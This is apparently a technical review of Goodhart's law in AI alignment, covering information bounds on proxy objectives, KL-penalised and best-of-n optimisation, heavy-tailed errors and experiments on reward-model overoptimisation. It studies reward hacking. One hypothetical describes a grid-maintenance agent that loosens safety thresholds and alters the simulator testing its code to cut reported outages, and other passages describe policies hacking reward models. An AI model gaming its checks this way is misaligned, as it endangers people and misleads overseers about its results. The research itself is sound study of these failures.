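Information is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Here, U and V are whole functions, not the scores of a single option. Suppose there are ten outcomes, each equally likely to be good or bad. A proxy that records three of them correctly and omits the rest carries 3 bits of information about true utility. A proxy that records all ten, each with a 10% chance of error, carries 0.53 bits per outcome, or 5.3 in total.

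V can't contain more information about U than the message does, so a message of fixed length needs at least I(U; V) bits. A variable-length message could be slightly shorter on average, but by at most about 23 bits for a proxy with 2.3 million bits.

A proxy can carry many bits about U and still be unsafe. V = −U contains all the information about U, but maximising it minimises U. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a less contrived example, in which an agent controls two railway switches. People value the three safe settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and a crash at 0. A proxy can match these values on the safe settings but give the crash a 1. Cross and colleagues prove that if no state has a perfect U of 1, a proxy that is wrong about only one state can lead to the worst state, however many states there are. The information theorem can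 therefore rule out proxies with too few bits, but it can't show that a proxy is safe.

### Two ways of acting without information

The model has two baselines, neither of which uses information about U. The first is the average U of the best policy someone could choose without knowing either U or the details of the environment. The second is the average U when a capable agent that knows the environment maximises an objective unrelated to U.

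Competently optimising a proxy can be far worse than acting at random. Suppose an AI agent maintains software for an electricity grid. If it acts at random, it probably won't produce any change that people accept, and the grid will run as before. If it competently minimises the number of outages, it may notice that most outages are protective shutdowns, loosen the safety thresholds that trigger them, and alter the simulator that tests its code, creating a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

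Doing little is usually safe because people have already arranged the world to suit themselves. A capable agent with an unrelated goal can move the world far from this arrangement, and in the model the outcome is no better on average than a random attainable one. A random choice is disastrous in this setting, so the earlier guarantee that selection with independent errors is never worse than random choice provides little safety.

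Marklund and colleagues now consider the second baseline problematic because it depends on what such an agent would achieve, which isn't obvious. They replace the pair with *baseline value*, the average U if nobody deploys the agent, and *orthogonal value*, the average U when the course of events is drawn independently of U from the simplest distribution, meaning the one with the shortest program. In their 48-by-48 grid example, baseline value is about 7.8 and orthogonal value is 0. About 4.1 of the difference comes from the favourable starting position and 3.7 from continued human improvements.

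The change makes no difference under the theorem's own assumptions, because every outcome has the same expected U, so any outcome chosen without information about U has the same average U. This revision seems to be the only published response to the model so far.

### Why the bits add up

The researchers explain the theorem with a toy case. In an infinite list of outcomes, each is safe (U = 1) with probability 0.01 and unsafe (U = 0) otherwise, and each is attainable with probability one in a million. The designer must send the message before anyone knows which outcomes are attainable. The agent then learns which are attainable and picks the one with the highest V. The designer wants that choice to be safe at least half the time.

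1. Give every outcome a random label from 1 to 1,000,000, then draw one label at random and make only the outcomes with that label attainable. Each outcome then has the right chance of being attainable.
2. For each label, one outcome has the highest V. The agent picks the top outcome for whichever label comes up, so its average U is the average, over all million labels, of the chance that the top outcome is safe.
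3. Without information about U, a top outcome is safe with probability q = 0.01. Raising this probability to s takes at least KL(s‖q) = s log₂(s/q) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − q)) bits. This is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For s = 0.5 it is 2.33 bits.
4. No outcome has two labels, and the utilities of different outcomes are independent, so information about one label's top outcome doesn't help with another's. The costs add up.
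5. Concentrating on a few labels doesn't save anything, because the cost rises faster and faster as s increases. Making one of two top outcomes certainly safe and ignoring the other takes 6.64 bits, while raising both to 0.5 takes 4.66.

The proxy therefore needs at least 2.33 million bits. One can think of it as a list of safe outcomes that the agent works through until it finds one it can attain. With these numbers, the agent would have to try a million entries on average.

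The general theorem says that if the agent's average U is at least s, then

I(U; V) ≥ KL(s‖q) / A.

Here s is the *safety threshold*, which must be at least q. The *attainability* of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that understood the environment could bring it about, averaged over possible environments. A is the highest attainability of any outcome. q is the average U under the second baseline plus half its standard deviation. The proof needs the extra half standard deviation only when U can be negative. The theorem assumes that the utilities of different outcomes are independent and follow the same distribution, and that U is unrelated to which outcomes are attainable.

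### From kilobytes to millions of terabytes

With a safety threshold of 0.5, a baseline term of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million, the bound is about 2.33 million bits, or 291 kilobytes, which is about the size of a short novel in plain text. Writing that much by hand would be laborious but feasible.

The researchers get a very different figure of millions or billions of terabytes for their coding agent. The next table shows what must hold for the theorem to give such a number, with s = 0.5 throughout.

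| Baseline term q | Attainability A | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 2.3 bits |
| 0.01 | One in a million | 291 kilobytes |
| 0.01 | One in a billion | 291 megabytes |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | One in a million | 21 megabytes |
| 2 to the power of −16 trillion | One in a million | 1 million terabytes |

The bound is inversely proportional to A but depends on q only through its logarithm. Even a baseline term of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ gives a bound of 21 megabytes. For the bound to reach a million terabytes at this attainability, q would need almost 5 trillion zeros after the decimal point.

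The researchers argue for the direction of these inputs but assume their sizes. It is plausible that a capable agent with an unrelated goal would achieve almost nothing of value, and that any exact sequence of future prompts, data and test logs would be very hard to bring about. But the researchers only suppose that specifying one outcome "might require, say, terabytes" and that the plan might need "perhaps millions or billions" of outcomes.

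The first supposition also equates the length of an outcome's full description with the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, which can be much smaller. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a world in the computer game Minecraft with a billion cells, each holding one of 440 types of block. Describing one such world exactly takes about 1.1 gigabytes. But if a safe world only needed the right blocks in a million particular cells, picking one out would take about 1.1 megabytes. If half of all worlds were safe, it would take one bit.

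It is hard to say how many bits of information about U current proxies contain. The reward models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, so even the largest set provides at most 300,000 bits, well short of 2.33 million. However, developers usually build reward models from language models already trained on a vast amount of human writing, and any information about U in that writing counts too.

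### When outcomes resemble one another

The independence assumption is very strong. Under it, learning that a blackout on Monday is terrible gives no information about how bad a blackout on Tuesday would be. If U is instead a weighted sum of 20 known features with 32-bit weights, 640 bits are enough to specify U for every outcome, however many outcomes there are and however hard each is to attain.

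*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) relates this to how varied the possible reward functions are. A class of reward functions *shatters* a set of answer pairs if every possible pattern of preferences over those pairs fits some function in the class. If a class can shatter arbitrarily large sets, no learning method can guarantee good answers for every function in it. Independent utilities are an extreme case, since any pattern is possible. Human preferences are surely more regular, but the 20-feature example goes too far the other way by assuming that the designer already knows every feature that matters.

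The researchers also prove a version of the bound that allows some generalisation. They divide the outcomes into known groups and assume that U is the same for every outcome in a group but independent between groups. The bound keeps its form, but A becomes the attainability of a whole group, meaning the chance of being able to bring about at least one outcome in it.

How much generalisation helps depends on how attainability varies within a group. Suppose each group has 1,000 outcomes, each attainable with probability one in a million. If these chances are independent, the probability that a group contains an attainable outcome is about one in a thousand, and the bound falls from 2.33 million bits to about 2,330. If the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, the bound doesn't fall. The researchers assume the second case when they argue that generalisation is unlikely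 to solve the problem.

The first case seems closer to the truth for many groups. One example is the group of all outcomes in which the grid runs normally for a year. Each exact sequence of events depends on the weather and on demand, so hardly any of them is attainable individually, but a competent operator can nearly always achieve one of them. Because A is the *largest* attainability, one such group is enough to reduce the bound to a few bits. The theorem would then no longer rule out a short message, though it wouldn't show that a short message is sufficient.

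The other independence condition, that U is unrelated to what is attainable, may also be too pessimistic. Marklund and colleagues note that people want oxygen because they evolved on a planet that has it. Evolution could similarly make attainable outcomes better on average than arbitrary ones.

### Scoring outcomes in advance

In this model, V scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. Suppose V could instead score policies, and gave a 1 to the best policy chosen in ignorance and a 0 to every other policy. This proxy contains no information about U, yet an agent that maximised it perfectly would achieve the first baseline. For the grid, that policy might be to leave the code alone. The model excludes such objectives and even requires the agent to break ties between policies by looking at outcomes, so the theorem applies only to objectives that depend on outcomes alone. An agent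 that maximised this proxy would be safe but would do no better than the baseline, so the proxy is a way around the theorem only for someone who doesn't need the agent to do better.

The factor 1/A arises because the designer also sends everything in advance. In the toy case, the agent could instead list the outcomes it can attain and ask the designer to point to the first safe one. The answer would take about 8 bits on average, compared with at least 2.33 million for a plan that covers every contingency. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) makes a similar point with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. The genie could have asked, "are you really sure? even food?" before doing much damage. Van Roy adds that learning methods that can do this at scale are still needed. The designer must also be able to recognise a safe outcome on the list,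 which evaluators with a limited view often can't.

### Few bits and limited optimisation

The lower bound assumes that the agent maximises V perfectly. The researchers' last theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, relaxes this. The agent starts from P₀, which chooses at random among the policies that are tied for best in ignorance. It then chooses a probability distribution P over policies that maximises

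λ × E(V | P) − KL(P‖P₀),

where λ is the optimisation pressure. The second term is the usual KL penalty for moving away from a starting point.

The theorem states that for any positive number of bits, some proxy V carrying at most that many bits about U, with some λ > 0, yields an average U above the first baseline. It requires only that there be finitely many policies and outcomes, and that the policies tied for best when U is unknown sometimes differ in their actual U.

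The proof uses the noisy measurement function V = kU + noise, where the noise is independent of U. A small enough k makes the number of bits as small as desired. As λ rises from zero, average U at first increases at a rate of k times the expected variance of U among the tied policies. This rate is positive whenever those policies can differ in U, so a small enough positive λ then always raises average U.

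The gain can be tiny. Suppose one policy gives U = 1 and another gives U = 0, and nobody knows which is which. Choosing at random gives an average U of 0.5. With k = 0.1 and noise of standard deviation 1, V carries about 0.004 bits of information about U, and even maximising V perfectly raises the average only to 0.528. If there is just one best ignorant policy, the theorem guarantees no gain, because every other policy has an infinite penalty and the agent can't switch.

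The theorem also doesn't imply that light optimisation helps with every proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with five possible outputs and an average U of 0.31 before optimisation. One proxy overrates poor outputs that are rare at first, and as optimisation increases, average U rises to about 0.67 and later falls to 0.40. Another proxy has its largest error on an output that is already common, and optimising it lowers average U from the start. The proxy score rises in both cases, as it did in every version of the pool example.

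The theorem also doesn't give a way to find the right λ, so the stopping problem from Armstrong's model remains. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the largest gain grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data added less than the one before. The researchers located each peak by checking a gold reward model at every level of optimisation, which a designer can't do without observing U.

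## Ways of optimising, and experiments with a stand-in for true utility

A designer who wants to stop before U falls needs a measure of how hard an agent has optimised V. The models so far share no such measure, because "optimise V" means different things in different models.

| What "optimise V" means | What sets the pressure | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the options above a threshold | The fraction α kept | El-Mhamdi and Hoang, Thomas and Kwa |
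| Draw n options and take the one with the highest V | The number n | Coste and colleagues |
| Maximise V minus a penalty for leaving a base policy | The weight λ on V | Goldilocks' Law |
| Find the highest V among all feasible states | Nothing, because the search is complete | Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell |
| Train on V and stop early | The number of training steps | The stopping rule described below |

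### Measuring optimisation with KL divergence

Researchers who train language models usually measure optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised policy P and the base policy P₀:

KL(P‖P₀) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / P₀(x)].

The sum runs over all possible outputs x. KL is zero if the policies are identical and infinite if P ever produces something that P₀ never does. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, which is about 1.44 bits. Keeping only the top fraction α of outputs makes each kept output 1/α times as likely, so the KL is ln(1/α), or 4.6 nats for the top 1%.

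*Best-of-n sampling* draws n outputs from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest V. The usual formula for its KL is

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 64, this is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.17 nats. The formula can be derived by giving each output a rank u, equal to the share of the base policy's outputs that score below it. Best-of-n sampling multiplies the probability of an output with rank u by n × u^(n−1). Among the selected outputs, ln u averages −1/n, so the logarithm of this factor averages ln n − (n − 1)/n.

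The derivation assumes that the same output hardly ever appears twice among the n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that in general the formula is only an upper bound. Suppose a model has two possible answers, each with probability 1/2. However large n is, the true KL never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.17 nats for n = 64 and grows without limit as n increases. The formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely output. If no output has a probability above one in a million, the error is less than 0.01 nats for n = 64. The formula therefore works well for long answers but not for yes-or-no ones.

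With a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to exp(λV). The next table compares three methods, each at a KL of 3.17 nats, when V is normally distributed. The last column applies them to the invented citation field, where U and V have a correlation of 0.5.

| Method | Average V, in standard deviations | Average U |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the top 4.2% | 2.14 | 1.07 |
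| Best of 64 | 2.34 | 1.17 |
| KL penalty | 2.52 | 1.26 |

No policy can do better than the last row, because at a KL divergence of K nats, the mean of a normally distributed quantity can shift by at most √(2K) standard deviations.

### A very high score for a very small penalty

Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty may not protect U when the error has a heavy tail. If V is heavy-tailed under the base policy, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy within that limit reaches the target score on average.

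Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1, and U is normal with standard deviation 1. A new policy raises the probability of errors above t to 10/t and scales down the probabilities of smaller errors in proportion. Errors above t average 1.5t, so average V rises by about 15.

| t | Share of outputs with an error above t | KL in nats | Rise in average V | Largest possible change in average U |
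|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | About 15 | 0.55 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | About 15 | 0.07 |
| 10 million | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | About 15 | 0.01 |

With a normal error of the same variance, raising the average error by 15 would take 150 nats. The last column comes from the √(2K) limit and doesn't assume independence. If U and e are independent, average U doesn't change at all. (The chi-squared divergence from the section on correlated proxies would be about 100,000 in the first row, so a penalty on it would rule this policy out.)

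The theorem shows that such policies exist but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed penalty weight, V and the KL will more likely both grow, and U may grow too. They are more worried about training that holds the KL at a fixed target. If a policy already gets most of its score from rare, enormous errors, it can make those errors larger within the same KL only by making them rarer or by letting its other answers get worse, and the second option lowers the proxy score less.

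The result for light tails is much better. If U and e are independent and light-tailed, and U has no upper limit, average U grows without bound as the penalty weakens. If both are normal, average U rises by λ times the variance of U. But the theorem seems to need tails lighter than an exponential. With an exponential error of mean 1 and a normal U with standard deviation 1, average U rises by λ, but average V becomes infinite when λ reaches 1, and no best policy exists for weaker penalties. Average U therefore gains at most one standard deviation, which is also the limit under a strict threshold.

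### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens (word fragments) with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that the larger model's scores for random strings had an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

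They also searched for strings with extreme scores. The best one they found was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats. That policy's average score would rise by less than 0.03. So this string can't be used to build the policy in the theorem, which gets a huge score at almost no KL.

These measurements concern V, not e. A light-tailed V suggests a light-tailed e, but heavy tails in U and e could in principle cancel. The search also covered only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. A score over texts of limited length cannot strictly have a heavy tail, because there are only finitely many such texts. It can only look heavy-tailed over some range, and the range that matters is the one a policy can reach.

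### Why true reward can turn down during training

Unlike the results above, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the path that training takes and explains why U can first rise and then fall along it. The paper uses a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state.

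As in Skalse and colleagues' theorem, each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. Average U and average V are linear in these frequencies, so each average rises fastest in a single direction. The possible points fill a solid with flat sides.

Training roughly follows the direction of V. While the path is inside the solid, U also rises as long as the directions of U and V are less than 90° apart. When the path reaches a side, it has to turn and follow that side, which may lower U. After each turn, V rises more slowly and U is more likely to fall.

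The earlier example of two goods from a common pool, with U = x + 2y and V = x, has the same geometry. The directions of U and V are 63° apart. U rises from 22 to 30 as the path approaches the limit on x + y, then falls to 20 as the path moves along that limit.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this picture. If the angle between U and V is known to be at most θ, the agent should stop once the rise in V per unit of distance travelled drops below sin θ times V's rate of increase in its own direction. In the pool example, V rises by 1 per unit of distance before the limit and by 0.71 along it.

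| Value of one unit of y | Actual angle | Bound θ given to the agent | sin θ | Where the agent stops | U there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63° | 63° | 0.89 | At the limit | 30 |
| 0.5 | 27° | 27° | 0.45 | At the highest V | 20 |
| 0.5 | 27° | 63° | 0.89 | At the limit | 15 |
| 2 | 63° | 40° | 0.64 | At the highest V | 20 |

In the first two rows, the rule stops at the best point on the path. The agent doesn't need to know the size of the pool in advance, because it can tell it has reached the limit when V starts to rise more slowly relative to the total change in its behaviour. In the third row, the bound is too cautious, and U ends up 5 units lower than it could have been. In the last row, the bound is wrong, and U ends up below its starting value of 22.

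The agent therefore can't apply the rule without a reliable bound on the angle. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the data used to learn the proxy, or from expert judgements of true reward. Unlike the correlation in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, the angle doesn't depend on how often a base policy visits each state. Close agreement between U and V in ordinary behaviour may therefore be weak evidence that the angle is small.

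The researchers tested how often optimising a proxy eventually lowers true reward from an earlier peak. They generated random rewards for small simulated environments, including grids and trees, and blended pairs of these rewards to make proxies of varying quality. True reward fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The stopping rule, given the correct angle, prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment.

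The 19.3% figure depends on which environments and rewards the researchers chose to generate, so it isn't an estimate of how often real proxies fail. The experiment's advantage over any test with human preferences is that the researchers knew U exactly, because they had defined it themselves.

### Gold reward models

In experiments with language models, researchers usually use a large reward model as the stand-in for U. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) established this approach in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using GPT-3 models, which are now several generations old. Their stand-in, the "gold" reward model, had 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of these labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the language model's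 gold score.

Let d be the square root of the KL. The rise in gold score closely followed these two curves:

- best-of-n sampling: d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b). With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which is reached by taking the best of about 1,400 samples. The researchers proposed this curve after seeing data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. OpenAI reports in a post that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation could typically reach a similar KL before the true objective began to fall.

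The first term in each curve resembles the theoretical result for normally distributed quantities, where average U rises in proportion to √KL. If the errors were normally distributed and independent of U, b would be zero and the gold score would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the second term mainly to extremal failures, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

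Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they were more robust. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score, so KL is a poor way to compare the two methods. A training step can also increase KL by changing the model's behaviour in ways that affect neither V nor U. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, although the researchers warn that this may depend heavily on their training settings.

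### Later measurements

Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. Over-optimisation can therefore occur without a separate reward model.

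Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the constants depend on the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* supplies a theoretical limit. If the true utilities of different answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, then M comparisons and a KL of K nats can raise average U by at most

σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1%, for example, 3,000 comparisons support a KL of about 4.1 nats and 300,000 support about 8.7. Beyond that point, more optimisation can't raise the limit.

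The paper tested the effect of data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and best-of-n sampling up to n = 8,192. The predicted square root of log M accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in the highest gold score, even when noise had reversed about a third of the labels. A plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxies, so the exact shape of the relationship remains uncertain. Best-of-n sampling chooses among answers that a fixed model has already written, so the experiments don't show whether the rule holds when training changes the model.

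Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained models using AI judges that compare pairs of stories. Their gold judge, which has 32 billion parameters, was trained on votes on Reddit stories and agreed with 79% of held-out votes. It labelled the data for two kinds of smaller judge, one that gave a verdict immediately and one that reasoned first.

At every size, the judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of stories more often than the judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, training with the judges that answered immediately produced a story-writing model with a higher peak gold rating. Partly trained judges gave a similar result. Training with a reasoning judge that was 79.2% accurate produced a better writer than training with a later version of the same judge that was 82.3% accurate.

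The ranking of two proxies on ordinary data can reverse once a policy has optimised them, which matters for any model that describes a proxy by its accuracy under a base policy. The two kinds of judge also differed in training method, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning caused the reversal.

### When the gold model is also a proxy

Let G be the gold score. If all three quantities are in the same units, the error splits into two parts:

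V − U = (V − G) + (G − U).

Experiments with gold models can measure the gap between V and G, but not the gap between G and U. Proxies trained on gold labels will also tend to learn G's errors. For example, if both V and G reward confident but false answers, training can raise both scores while U falls. Gao and colleagues call the gap between labels and what people actually want the main limitation of their work.

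Laidlaw and colleagues ran into this problem. They trained an agent on the stand-in for U in every environment except the chatbot. There, they found that a policy could hack the larger reward model too, given enough optimisation. The gold score is therefore a reasonable guide only while the policy is optimising something else, and perhaps only for a limited time.

Raychev and colleagues also have reason to doubt their gold ratings. The gold judge belongs to the same model family as the smaller judges and, like the more successful kind of smaller judge, gives its verdict without reasoning. When a different, larger judge compared stories from the two kinds of training, it chose those from the immediate-verdict judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. In one setting, 94% of the stories by the immediate-verdict judge's best-rated writer began with the same line. The gold judge still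 rated that writer highly, though most readers would probably count the repetition against it.

### Which assumptions have measurements behind them

The experiments test some assumptions of the formal models much better than others.

| Assumption | Evidence so far | Still unmeasured in these studies |
|---|---|---|
| The error has light, or heavy, tails | The scores of two older reward models look light-tailed | The tail of V − U itself |
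| The error is independent of U | Gold scores peak and then fall, which independent normal errors would rule out | How the error depends on U |
| V correlates with U under the base policy | Proxies agree with gold scores, and one gold judge agrees with past votes | The correlation with U |
| U and V are within a known angle | Exact values in small simulated environments | The angle in any real task |
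| Gains grow with √KL at first | Fitted curves up to about 10 nats | The same curves with people as judges |
| More comparisons allow more optimisation | Peak gold scores for 600 to 300,000 comparisons | How much the proxy already knew about U before training on them |
| The measurement function stays fixed | True by design, because the policies could not alter the scoring program | What happens to the curves when a policy can |

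The second row is less direct than it looks. A falling gold score could also come from heavy-tailed errors, and the row shows how V relates to G, not to U.

Researchers could fill some of the gaps by asking people to judge outputs at every level of optimisation. Gao and colleagues used a gold model instead because fitting such curves takes more human judgements than they could afford. Human judgements would still be measurements of U by evaluators with a limited view.
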